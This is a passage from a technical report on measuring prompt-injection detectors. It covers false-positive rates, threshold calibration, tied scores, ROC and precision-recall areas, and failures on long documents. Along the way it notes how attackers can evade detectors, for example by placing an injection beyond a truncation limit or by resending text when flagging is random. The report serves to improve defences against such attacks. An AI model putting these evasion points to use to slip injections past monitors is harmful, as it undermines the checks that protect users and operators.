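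Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, even for texts the model misclassified. In one case, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. False positives with scores this high force the threshold up, so attacks with slightly lower scores pass.

The effect of reasoning varied. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's recall fell only from 31.8% to 29.5% when it reasoned, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 36.1% to 24.1%. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. When it reasoned, QwQ-32B made few false alarms on this set, even at its default threshold.

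Averaging the scores from the two modes raised QwQ-32B's recall on CovidQA further, to 79.2%, but averaging doesn't always help. On the unsafe-text sets, it gave Qwen2.5-32B a recall of 33.0%, lower than the model's recall without reasoning. Instructing a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped in some cases, raising QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on one set from 21.5% to 40.1%. Developers of an injection judge would need to test it with and without reasoning at the FPR they intend to use.

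### Choosing the false-positive rate

The right FPR depends on how many false alarms an operator can handle. In the running example of a million daily inputs with 100 attacks, staff who can review 500 false alarms a day need an FPR of about 0.05%. The next table applies the recall figures for the largest PromptShield model to that service, assuming its test results would hold there.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
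|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 48 | about 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 65 | about 28 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 88 | about 180 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | about 710 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with having no detector. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1% catches seven more attacks but adds about 5,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one missed attack is worse than about 710 false alarms. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms should stop at 0.1%.

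Many studies fix the FPR at 1% because their test sets are too small for anything stricter. With 585 benign inputs, recall at 0.1% FPR can only be measured by allowing no false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda report recall at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR. In the example service, a 10% FPR would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

Recall at several FPRs is more informative than recall at one, because it can change quickly between them. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model with reasoning caught 13.8% of unsafe texts at 1% FPR, 32.2% at 3% and 46.0% at 5%. An operator who must catch a certain share of attacks can instead fix recall and compare FPRs. Researchers studying how to recognize unfamiliar inputs commonly do this, with recall fixed at 95%.

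The FPR should also apply to the unit that users notice, such as a whole task. In Liu's attack-free tasks, PIGuard's default FPR of 29.5% per output would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Developers can use the same four-step procedure to limit the share of tasks blocked, by sorting the highest output score from each attack-free task instead of every output's score. A task is blocked if its highest score is at or above the threshold. With Liu's 97 tasks, a 1% limit allows no blocked tasks, because 1% of 97 is less than one. If false alarms are independent and each task has 20 outputs, a 1% limit requires an FPR of about 0.05% per output. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) likewise sets the limit per document for long documents that a detector processes in pieces.

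### Choosing the threshold in advance

Choosing a threshold on the test set makes a detector look better than it would perform in deployment. Liu chose each detector's threshold on the same benign outputs he used to evaluate it, and acknowledged that this favoured the detectors. Jacob and colleagues also chose thresholds on their test data, and wrote that they should have used their validation data. They chose the rival detectors' thresholds the same way, so the rivals had the same advantage.

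An operator has to choose a threshold before the real inputs arrive. A test can imitate this by setting the threshold on a separate calibration set and applying it unchanged to the test set. The FPR on the test set will usually miss the target slightly, so the report should give the actual FPR alongside the recall. Shire and Kim likewise fixed their thresholds before testing, but chose them to maximize F1.

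Even with separate data, a small calibration set can set the threshold too low. Suppose it holds n benign inputs, and the threshold sits just above the score in place k + 1. A new benign input from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and it triggers a false alarm if it falls in the first k + 1. Its chance of doing so is therefore

expected FPR = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

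With 585 calibration inputs and k = 5, the expected FPR on new inputs is 6/586, or 1.02%, close enough to the 1% target. With 100 inputs and k = 1, it is 2/101, or about 2%, twice the target. *PVDetector* (2026) calibrated thresholds on 100 benign queries to keep the FPR at or below 1%, then tested on the remaining samples. If its procedure used the one false alarm this limit allows, the expected FPR on new queries was about 2%.

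The remedy is to choose the largest k for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) does not exceed the target. With 100 inputs, k is 0 and the threshold goes just above the highest benign score, giving an expected FPR of 0.99%. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so any particular threshold can still be too low or too high.

### Describing the benign inputs

"Recall at 1% FPR" means little unless the report also identifies the benign inputs used to set the threshold. When Jacob and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of benign application prompts, their main detector flagged 1.61% of chat messages, and a version trained without chat data flagged 2.15%.

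The gap widened at stricter settings. At the threshold that gave a 0.05% false-positive rate on application prompts, the main detector flagged 0.06% of chat messages and the version without chat training flagged 0.32%. If 900,000 of the million daily inputs were chat messages, the version without chat training would raise 2,880 false alarms a day on them, compared with 450 at a rate of 0.05%. However, it also caught more attacks at that threshold (70.9% against 53.7%), so it would suit a developer whose application never handles chat.

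Hard benign inputs cause larger shifts. Shire and Kim tested their detectors at every threshold on benign prompts about security and similar topics, taken from public collections. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test set and an FPR of 10% or less on these prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest FPR for DeBERTa-v3 was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs.

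An evaluation can use a single threshold and report the FPR separately for each kind of benign input, such as chat, application prompts, tool outputs and hard cases. An operator can then weight each rate by that kind's share of the service's traffic. If the system can identify the source of each input, it can also use a different threshold for each source.

The report should also specify which score was used. Prompt Guard 1 gives separate probabilities for injections and jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues used only the jailbreak probability, on the developers' advice, whereas Liu added the two. Their results for the model are therefore based on different scores as well as different test data.

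### Tied scores

Some detectors give many inputs the same score, and no threshold can separate tied inputs. Suppose the target FPR allows five false alarms, but seven benign inputs share the top score of 1.00. A threshold of 1.00 flags all seven and exceeds the limit, while any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall at the target FPR is therefore zero, even if most of the attacks also score 1.00.

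This probably explains an odd result in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for a tool that uses a language model to check an agent's tool calls and their outputs. The page lists results for six models on 1,000 synthetic samples, half of them attacks. One metric is ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores rank attacks above benign inputs (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The smallest GPT-4.1 model, gpt-4.1-nano, has a ROC-AUC of 0.9431 but a recall of 0.000 at 1% FPR. The other five models have recalls between 0.986 and 0.998 at the same FPR.

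The page doesn't explain the zero, but its other figures suggest tied scores. At a threshold that catches at least 80% of the attacks, gpt-4.1-nano's precision is 0.982. With 500 attacks and 500 benign samples, that means at least 400 attacks caught and only seven or eight false alarms, an FPR of about 1.5%, while the 1% limit allows five false alarms. Without ties, a threshold raised just enough to eliminate two or three false alarms would be very unlikely to miss all the attacks caught before. The score is a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0, and language models may well use only a few round values for such scores. The zero would also appear if at least six benign samples scored higher than every attack, but that seems less likely given the high precision.

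Chegini and colleagues observed the same problem when they prompted QwQ-32B to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and compared this with the probability it assigned to the label. Without reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% using the label probability and 10.0% using the stated number. On XSTest, one of the test sets, recall fell from 94.9% to zero. The two scores mostly ranked the texts in a similar order, so the authors suspected that the stated numbers were too coarse to adjust the threshold finely.

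Scores can tie even when they are not stated confidences. Jacob and colleagues recorded a recall of zero wherever they could find no usable threshold for the target FPR. Their own DeBERTa-v3 detector received a zero for this reason at an FPR of 0.05%, although it caught 31.5% of attacks at 0.1%. In membership inference, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) found that about 3,500 examples from outside the training data had an error of exactly zero, so an attack that used the error as its score could not achieve an FPR below about 33%.

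A zero can also result from having too few benign samples. OpenAI's newer documentation page, *prompt injection detection*, gives results on different data with only 97 benign samples. A single false alarm is an FPR of 1.03%, so the 1% limit allows none, and recall drops to zero if even one benign sample shares the top score. The page reports recall of 0.5845 for gpt-5 and zero for both gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1.

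The best remedy for ties is a finer score. The probability a judge model assigns to its label is usually better than a number it writes out, and developers should store it without rounding. The system could flag any remaining tied inputs at random. If seven benign inputs tied at the top score and five false alarms were allowed, flagging each tied input with probability 5/7 would give five false alarms on average. If 80% of attacks also had that score, recall would be about 57%. But an attacker who could resend the same text would soon get it through. An evaluation can instead report the detector's lowest achievable FPR above zero and the recall at that point. For gpt-4.1-nano, this would probably be an FPR of about 1.5% and a recall of at least 80%.

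## Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the rate the evaluator picks. Two common measures avoid that choice by combining a detector's results at every threshold into one number. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of recall against FPR, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Both include thresholds that no operator would use, so two detectors with similar areas can perform very differently at the thresholds an operator would choose.

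### The ROC curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from early work on radar. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest, and at each step plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores give a diagonal line, so chance corresponds to an area of 0.5.

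ROC-AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting as half. This is because when the threshold is just above a benign input's score, recall is the share of attacks that outscore that input. Repeating this for every benign input, from the highest score to the lowest, moves the FPR from 0 to 1 in equal steps, so the average of these recalls is the area under the curve.

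Two hypothetical detectors show what this average can hide. Detector A scores 70% of attacks above every benign input but cannot distinguish the other 30% from benign inputs. Its recall rises linearly from 70% at an FPR of zero to 100% at an FPR of 100%. Detector B scores 70% of benign inputs below every attack but cannot distinguish the other 30% from attacks. Its recall rises linearly from zero at an FPR of zero to 100% at an FPR of 30%, and stays there.

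Each detector ranks 70% of attack-benign pairs correctly and orders the rest at random, so both have a ROC-AUC of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. But at 1% FPR, A catches 70.3% of attacks and B catches 3.3%. In the million-input service, A would catch 70 attacks a day and B only three, for the same number of false alarms. B catches more than A only when the FPR is above 23%, which means over 230,000 false alarms a day. B's lead at those unusable rates cancels out A's lead at lower rates in the ROC-AUC.

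FPRs below 1% occupy only a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches no attacks until its FPR reaches 1%, and every attack after that, has a ROC-AUC of 0.99. In general, a ROC-AUC guarantees only that

recall at a given FPR ≥ 1 − (1 − ROC-AUC) / FPR

The minimum recall guaranteed by the ROC-AUC is useful when the area is extremely close to 1. PIDS-Bench (Shire and Kim) reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.9983 for DeBERTa-v3, which implies a recall of at least 83% at 1% FPR on the same data. At 0.1% FPR, the same area does not guarantee any recall above zero.

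### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve has recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, precision rises when the next input flagged is an attack and falls when it is benign, so a curve from real data is jagged.

Evaluators usually estimate PR-AUC by average precision:

average precision = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Here Rᵢ and Pᵢ are recall and precision at the i-th threshold, counting down from the highest, and R₀ is zero. If no scores are tied, this is the same as setting the threshold at each attack's score in turn and averaging the precisions.

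Suppose three attacks score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and five benign inputs score 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.95 flags one attack and nothing else, for a precision of 1. A threshold of 0.80 flags two attacks and one benign input, for a precision of 2/3. A threshold of 0.40 flags three of each, for a precision of 1/2. Average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.72. The attacks outscore benign inputs in 11 of the 15 possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.73.

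If the test set contained ten copies of each benign input, ROC-AUC would still be 0.73, because the share of correctly ranked pairs would not change. The three precisions would become 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and average precision would fall to 0.42.

Some programs instead join the measured points with straight lines and compute the area underneath. Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that this is wrong for precision-recall curves. A straight line between two points on a ROC curve is valid because an operator who switches at random between the two thresholds gets a recall and an FPR on that line. Precision doesn't average this way because it depends on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs among the alarms.

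Detector A shows how large the error from drawing a straight line between measured points can be. Suppose attacks make up 1 in 1,000 inputs and an evaluator measures A at only two points. At the first, recall is 70% and precision is 1. At the second, A flags every input, so recall is 100% and precision is 0.001. A straight line between these points gives a precision of about 0.50 at 85% recall. But A has to flag half of all benign inputs to reach that recall, which lowers its precision to 0.0017. The straight line gives an area of 0.85, while the true area is 0.70.

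### How PR-AUC changes with the base rate

If attacks are rare, A's precision is perfect up to 70% recall and close to zero beyond that, so its PR-AUC is about 0.70. To catch any given share of the attacks, B must flag 0.3 times that share of the benign inputs, so with r benign inputs per attack, its precision is 1 / (1 + 0.3r) at every recall. The table gives PR-AUC for both detectors and for random scores. ROC-AUC for A and B is 0.85 in every row.

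| Base rate | Detector A | Detector B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.033 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.0033 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.00033 | 0.0001 |

The last column is the no-skill baseline, which equals the base rate. A detector with random scores flags a random sample of the inputs, and attacks are as common in that sample as in the whole set. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to judge without the base rate. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) looked for malicious circuits hidden in computer chips, using a test set with 157 benign gates for every malicious one. Their best classifier had a PR-AUC of 0.637, roughly 100 times the no-skill baseline of about 0.006. The same PR-AUC would be poor on a balanced test set, where the baseline is 0.5.

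PR-AUCs from test sets with different proportions of attacks are not comparable, even for the same detector. Akinrele and Gowda trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs. On a test set drawn from the same sources as its training data, it had a PR-AUC of 0.954 and a ROC-AUC of 0.896. On a set with hard benign inputs, its PR-AUC fell to 0.908 while its ROC-AUC rose to 0.923. Attacks made up 73% of the first set and 50% of the second, so random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.73 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

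An evaluator can make results from two test sets comparable by using Bayes' rule to recalculate every precision at a common base rate. But a balanced test set usually has too few benign inputs to give a reliable estimate at a low base rate. The main test set of PIDS-Bench has 1,848 benign inputs. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a single false alarm among them would lower the estimated precision at 70% recall from 100% to 56%.

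### The case for PR-AUC on rare events

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare, because readers take a low FPR to mean that the classifier's alarms are reliable. People often extend this argument from the curves to the areas under them.

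1. When attacks are rare, an operator needs to know how many alarms will be real.
2. A ROC curve doesn't make this visible. An increase in FPR from 0.1% to 1% is a tiny step along the horizontal axis, but in the million-input service it adds about 9,000 false alarms a day.
3. A precision-recall curve shows the resulting drop in precision directly.
4. PR-AUC is therefore the better measure for comparing detectors of rare events.

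Detectors A and B support the argument. At a base rate of 0.1%, their ROC-AUCs are equal, but their PR-AUCs differ by a factor of about 200. However, the third step holds only if the evaluator uses a realistic base rate. On a balanced test set, B has a precision of 77% at every recall, and its precision-recall curve does not show that nearly all its alarms would be false in deployment.

For a given base rate, a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain nearly the same information, because recall and the false positive rate together determine precision. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. The two areas can therefore rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders only when the detectors' curves cross. Each area's ranking then depends on how much weight it gives to different parts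 of the curve.

### The case against PR-AUC

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the claim that PR-AUC is generally better when positives are rare. They analyse how each area responds to a model's mistakes and warn that PR-AUC can reward improvements unequally across groups.

If a benign input is ranked one place above an attack, swapping the two raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, because it corrects one pair. The effect on average precision depends on where the swap happens. If the benign input is in place k and the attack below it is the m-th attack from the top, the swap raises the precision at that attack from m / (k + 1) to m / k.

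In the million-input service, moving the highest-ranked attack from second place to first would raise average precision by 0.005. Moving the 95th-ranked attack from place 10,001 to place 10,000 would raise it by about 0.00000001. The first increase is roughly 500,000 times as large as the second.

The extra weight that average precision gives to the top of the ranking suits an analyst who works down the list and may stop at any point, but it is less suited to an operator with a fixed threshold. If the system sends the 500 highest-scoring inputs to a second check, their order doesn't matter. Moving an attack from place 501 to place 500 helps because the attack then gets checked, but average precision gives that change much less weight than a swap at the very top.

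Rarity alone doesn't determine which area is more useful. Suppose a third detector, C, ranks all the attacks among the highest-scoring 0.5% of benign inputs, spread evenly. At a base rate of 0.1%, its PR-AUC is 0.17, against 0.70 for detector A. But at 1% FPR, C catches every attack, while A catches 70.3%. ROC-AUC is the better guide to choosing between them at that FPR, because it is higher for C (0.9975) than for A (0.85).

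The choice between A and C depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If the system blocks them automatically, A is attractive because it can catch 70% of attacks with no false alarms. If the system sends them to a lightweight second check, C is better if the operator can accept an FPR above about 0.35%.

McDermott and colleagues argue that PR-AUC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common, and so widen disparities. For a prompt injection detector, the groups could be sources of text. Suppose injections are much more common in web pages than in internal documents. A detector whose scores reflect this difference will rank many web pages near the top, so correcting mistakes among web pages will usually raise PR-AUC more than correcting the same number among documents. A developer who selects models by PR-AUC may then neglect the documents.

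Focusing on web pages can be reasonable if every missed attack does the same damage and staff can check only a few alarms, because it will find more attacks. It is a poor choice if attacks in internal documents do more damage, or if attackers can switch to documents once the web pages are well guarded.

This criticism refutes the argument that rarity makes PR-AUC a better measure than ROC-AUC, but the argument for precision-recall curves still holds if the base rate is realistic. PR-AUC gives more weight to the thresholds with few false alarms, which is enough to separate A from B. However, that weighting depends on the base rate and the ranking, not on how many false alarms a particular operator can handle.

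### Partial ROC-AUC

Partial ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen maximum FPR. It lets an evaluator ignore higher FPRs without choosing a single threshold. With a limit of 10%, the largest possible area is 0.1, so evaluators usually rescale the result.

Dividing the partial area by the FPR limit gives the average recall over FPRs up to that limit. This is 0.715 for A and 0.167 for B, compared with 0.05 for random scores. The area can also be rescaled so that random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, in which case A has 0.85 and B has 0.56. A partial ROC-AUC is therefore ambiguous without both the limit and the scale.

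In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim report that DeBERTa-v3 has a higher PR-AUC than DistilBERT (0.9985 against 0.9979) but a lower partial ROC-AUC below 10% FPR (0.850 against 0.937). They interpret this reversal as evidence that DistilBERT ranks inputs better at low FPRs. Puzzlingly, they also report that DeBERTa-v3 has the higher recall at 1% FPR, 98.4% against 96.3%.

The figures for DeBERTa-v3 cannot all describe the same benign inputs. Recall never falls as the FPR rises, so it must be at least 98.4% between 1% and 10% FPR. Even if the detector caught nothing below 1% FPR, its average recall from 0% to 10% FPR would be at least 0.9 × 0.984 = 0.886. Rescaled so that random scores give 0.5, this minimum would be about 0.94. Both values are above the reported 0.850.

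Shire and Kim calculated the recall figures on benign inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They don't name the benign set or the scale for the partial areas, which must be scaled in some way because they exceed 0.1. Hard benign inputs might explain DeBERTa-v3's low value, since in one training run the model gave 32.1% of them a score of 0.9 or higher. A different calculation or a mistake could also explain it. The recall figures show DeBERTa-v3 ahead on ordinary inputs, and they are clearer evidence because their benign set is known.

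The tiny difference in PR-AUC doesn't help much either, because more than half the inputs in the test set are attacks.

### Results in which the areas and recall disagree

Liu found that giving a detector more information raised its ROC-AUC but lowered its recall at a low false-positive rate. The detector, a small encoder called Sheltron, accepts labels for the source of each piece of text. Liu used these labels to include the user's request with each tool output, so that Sheltron could check whether an instruction belonged to the task. On the AgentDojo outputs, ROC-AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but recall at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At that threshold, Sheltron caught about 39 of the 432 injected outputs, down from 87.

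Since recall at 1% FPR fell by more than half, the improvement in ROC-AUC must have come almost entirely from the part of the curve at higher FPRs. Using the default threshold didn't help, because the FPR there rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo's attack-free tasks and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, and Liu notes that such inputs may be unlike its training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether detectors in general benefit from knowing the user's request, but a developer who relied on ROC-AUC would have adopted a harmful change.

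Akinrele and Gowda compared models on several test sets and trained each model on three splits of the data. The table gives averages for two pairs of models. The hard benign set has 339 attacks and 339 hard benign inputs, and the standard set has 1,993 attacks and 1,993 benign inputs.

| Test set | Model | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benign | Word frequencies | 0.908 | 0.923 | 23.2% |
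| Hard benign | DeBERTa | 0.864 | 0.878 | 35.2% |
| Standard | Sentence embeddings | 0.768 | 0.803 | 6.3% |
| Standard | RoBERTa with rules | 0.788 | 0.801 | 9.9% |

On the hard benign set, the word-frequency model has larger areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at 1% FPR. At 10% FPR, the word-frequency model catches 75.2% of attacks and DeBERTa 64.3%, so the average ROC curves cross. DeBERTa's lead at 1% FPR is uncertain because its recall had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits.

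The results on the standard set are steadier, with standard deviations below one percentage point for recall at 1% FPR. One model classifies sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The other combines a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder with hand-written rules for signs of attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Their ROC-AUCs are almost equal, as with detectors A and B, but the second model catches over 50% more attacks at 1% FPR. PR-AUC ranks the two models in the same order as recall does, whereas the two metrics gave opposite rankings on the hard benign set.

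Akinrele and Gowda suggest that such gaps arise largely from poor calibration rather than poor ranking, though they acknowledge that they did not study calibration separately. Poor calibration can explain why a threshold chosen on one dataset works badly on another, but not the recall figures in the table, which they read off each test set's own ROC curve. That curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any recalibration that preserves the order leaves recall at 1% FPR and both areas unchanged. These models differ in how they rank the highest-scoring benign inputs against the attacks.

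### When to report each area

ROC-AUC measures how well a detector separates attacks from benign inputs over all possible thresholds. It is useful early in development, before anyone has chosen a threshold, for checking whether the scores contain any signal. Because it doesn't depend on the base rate, it also suits comparisons between test sets that have similar inputs but different proportions of attacks. Shire and Kim use it to compare detectors whose thresholds they set in different ways, but caution that it weights all parts of the curve equally.

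PR-AUC measures the average precision an operator would get when moving down the ranking from the first attack to the last. It is most useful when staff investigate alarms in order of score and the test set has about the same base rate as the service. Evaluators should report the test set's base rate beside the area and state whether they estimated the area using average precision or another method.

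Partial ROC-AUC suits an operator who knows the highest acceptable FPR but may later choose a stricter one. The area's upper FPR limit should be close to the rates under consideration. If a service can tolerate only 0.1% FPR, an area up to 10% mostly measures performance at unusable thresholds, since 99% of that range lies above the tolerable rate. Once an operator has settled on an FPR, recall at that rate is the figure to compare.

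## Why detectors behave differently on long inputs

A detector's recall and false-positive rate (FPR) can both change as its inputs get longer, even if the attacks stay the same. Developers mostly train and test detectors on short texts, but an agent may have to read a 40-page report or a whole code repository. The detector has to reduce each text to one score, however long it is. A detector that reads only the beginning misses later injections. One that averages over the whole text gives a short injection too little weight to detect it, and one that takes the highest score from any part raises more false alarms as the text grows.

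### Truncation

Fine-tuned encoders accept a limited number of tokens. The fifteen detectors that Liu compared have limits between 512 and 2,048. If the surrounding software truncates longer inputs, a document with an injection after the limit gets the same score as its clean version, and no threshold can separate the two.

Suppose a detector reads only the first 512 tokens of 10,000-token documents, and injections are equally likely to appear anywhere. Even if it flagged every injection it read, it would catch only about 5% of all injections. An attacker who knew the limit could avoid detection by placing the injection after the first 512 tokens. This failure would not show up in the FPR, because the detector also skips most of the benign text.

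Tests on short texts can't show whether a detector truncates long ones. The 250 indirect attacks in *Confidently Wrong* have a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. The study uses these lengths to rule out truncation as the cause of the misses it found. But a detector would get the same results on these inputs whether it read whole documents or discarded everything after 512 tokens.

The usual remedy is to cut the document into windows and score each one. If 512-token windows don't overlap, a boundary will split a 50-token injection about 10% of the time, and the detector may not recognize either part as an attack. Overlapping the windows by 50 tokens ensures that at least one contains the whole injection. For a 10,000-token document, this raises the number of windows from 20 to 22.

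### Averaging

Another way to use the whole text is to score every token and take the mean, as a mean-pooled linear probe does. If an injection of m tokens sits in an input of n tokens, then

mean score = b + (m / n) × (a − b)

where a is the average score of the injection's tokens and b is the average score of the others. A 50-token injection makes up half of a 100-token input but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one, so its effect on the mean is 1,000 times smaller.

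The table shows the effect of a 50-token injection with a = 8 and b = −2. The final score is the logistic function of the mean.

| Input length (tokens) | Mean score | Final score | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 100% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | −1.95 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 100,000 | −1.995 | 0.120 | 4% |
| Any length, no injection | −2.0 | 0.119 | – |

The last column assumes a separate threshold for each length and token scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. At 1,000 tokens, the detector misses the injection with the default threshold of 0.5 but catches it almost every time with a lower one. At 100,000 tokens, even the best threshold is nearly useless. Random variation in the mean score shrinks with the square root of the length, while the injection's effect shrinks in proportion to the length, so the effect eventually becomes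 too small to distinguish from the variation. Real documents also differ in subject and style, which makes their mean scores vary more than this calculation assumes.

An attention probe uses a weighted mean across tokens and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. This delays the dilution of an injection's signal as the input grows, but doesn't prevent it. If each of the injection's 50 tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they carry 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token input, but only 0.7% in a million-token input.

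In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in classifiers that detect harmful content rather than injections. They placed harmful texts among neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points across 15 test configurations.

Another test separated the effect of dilution from that of length by filling the same lengths with copies of the harmful text. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with these copies, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when the harmful text was placed among Wikipedia passages. Dilution therefore seems to explain most of the loss, although length alone also lowers recall.

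These classifiers are language models, which divide a fixed amount of attention across the input text. In the six models whose internals Chen and colleagues examined, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. Restricting the models to the harmful text raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while restricting them to the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful text is kept.

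A prompted judge may also become less accurate on long inputs even when it can still retrieve the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. The models also did worse when the filler was blank space.

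Du and colleagues tested mathematics, question answering and coding, so their results are only indirect evidence about detection. The results do suggest that a judge could find an injection in a long document and still misclassify it. As a remedy, they had the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem. A developer could ask a judge to quote any suspicious passages and then classify those passages alone.

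### Taking the maximum over windows

A detector that scores each window of a document separately can use the highest window score as the document's score. Harmless text in other windows then doesn't lower the score when a document contains an injection, but each benign window adds another chance of a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a benign window triggers a false alarm. For N independent windows, the formula given earlier for a task with several tool outputs becomes

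document FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Solving it for p gives the rate that each window must meet:

p = 1 − (1 − document FPR)^(1/N)

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* uses both forms.

| Windows | Document FPR at 0.1% per window | Document FPR at 1% per window | Rate per window for a 1% document FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.0010% |

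Meeting the stricter rate requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. If windows behaved like the inputs in the PromptShield benchmark, holding the document FPR to 1% would leave the largest PromptShield model with a recall of about 95% for one-window documents, 65% for ten windows and 48% for twenty.

At a fixed threshold, a detector's document-level recall can rise with document length because false alarms on benign windows make up for some missed injections. Suppose a detector flags 80% of windows that contain an injection and 1% of benign windows. In a 100-window document with one injected window, it flags at least one window 93% of the time, so its measured recall is 93%, but it also flags 63% of clean documents of the same length. Checking which window triggered each alarm would show how many of the detections were false alarms.

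Windows from the same document are rarely independent. They share a subject, an author and a format, so if one resembles an attack, others probably do too. Suppose 10% of documents are security manuals, and each window in a manual has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Other documents never trigger one. The average rate per window is then 1%, and assuming independence gives a document FPR of 63% at 100 windows. The actual document FPR is 10%, because only the manuals can trigger false alarms.

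This correlation reduces the number of flagged documents but concentrates them among certain users. In the example, a team that writes security manuals would have nearly all its documents flagged. An operator can't determine the strength of the correlation from the formula, so it is safer to set the threshold using whole benign documents, as described earlier for whole tasks.

### Probes on inputs of nearly a million tokens

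Kramár and colleagues compared averaging and taking the maximum on much longer inputs. Their probes look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like injections, these requests are rare and resemble harmless text about security.

In one study, researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs and chose the thresholds on short inputs too. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. To make long benign prompts, they took coding questions from the short test traffic and added code repositories before or after them. The resulting prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

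The table compares the main designs' results on short and long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained only one of these designs, the attention probe with long training, on long inputs.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
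| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| MultiMax, fewer heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
| Attention, long training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The two probes that average over the whole input miss most long attacks, as the dilution argument predicts. The paper attributes the attention probe's difficulty to flagging too much long text, but in its results the probe flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts.

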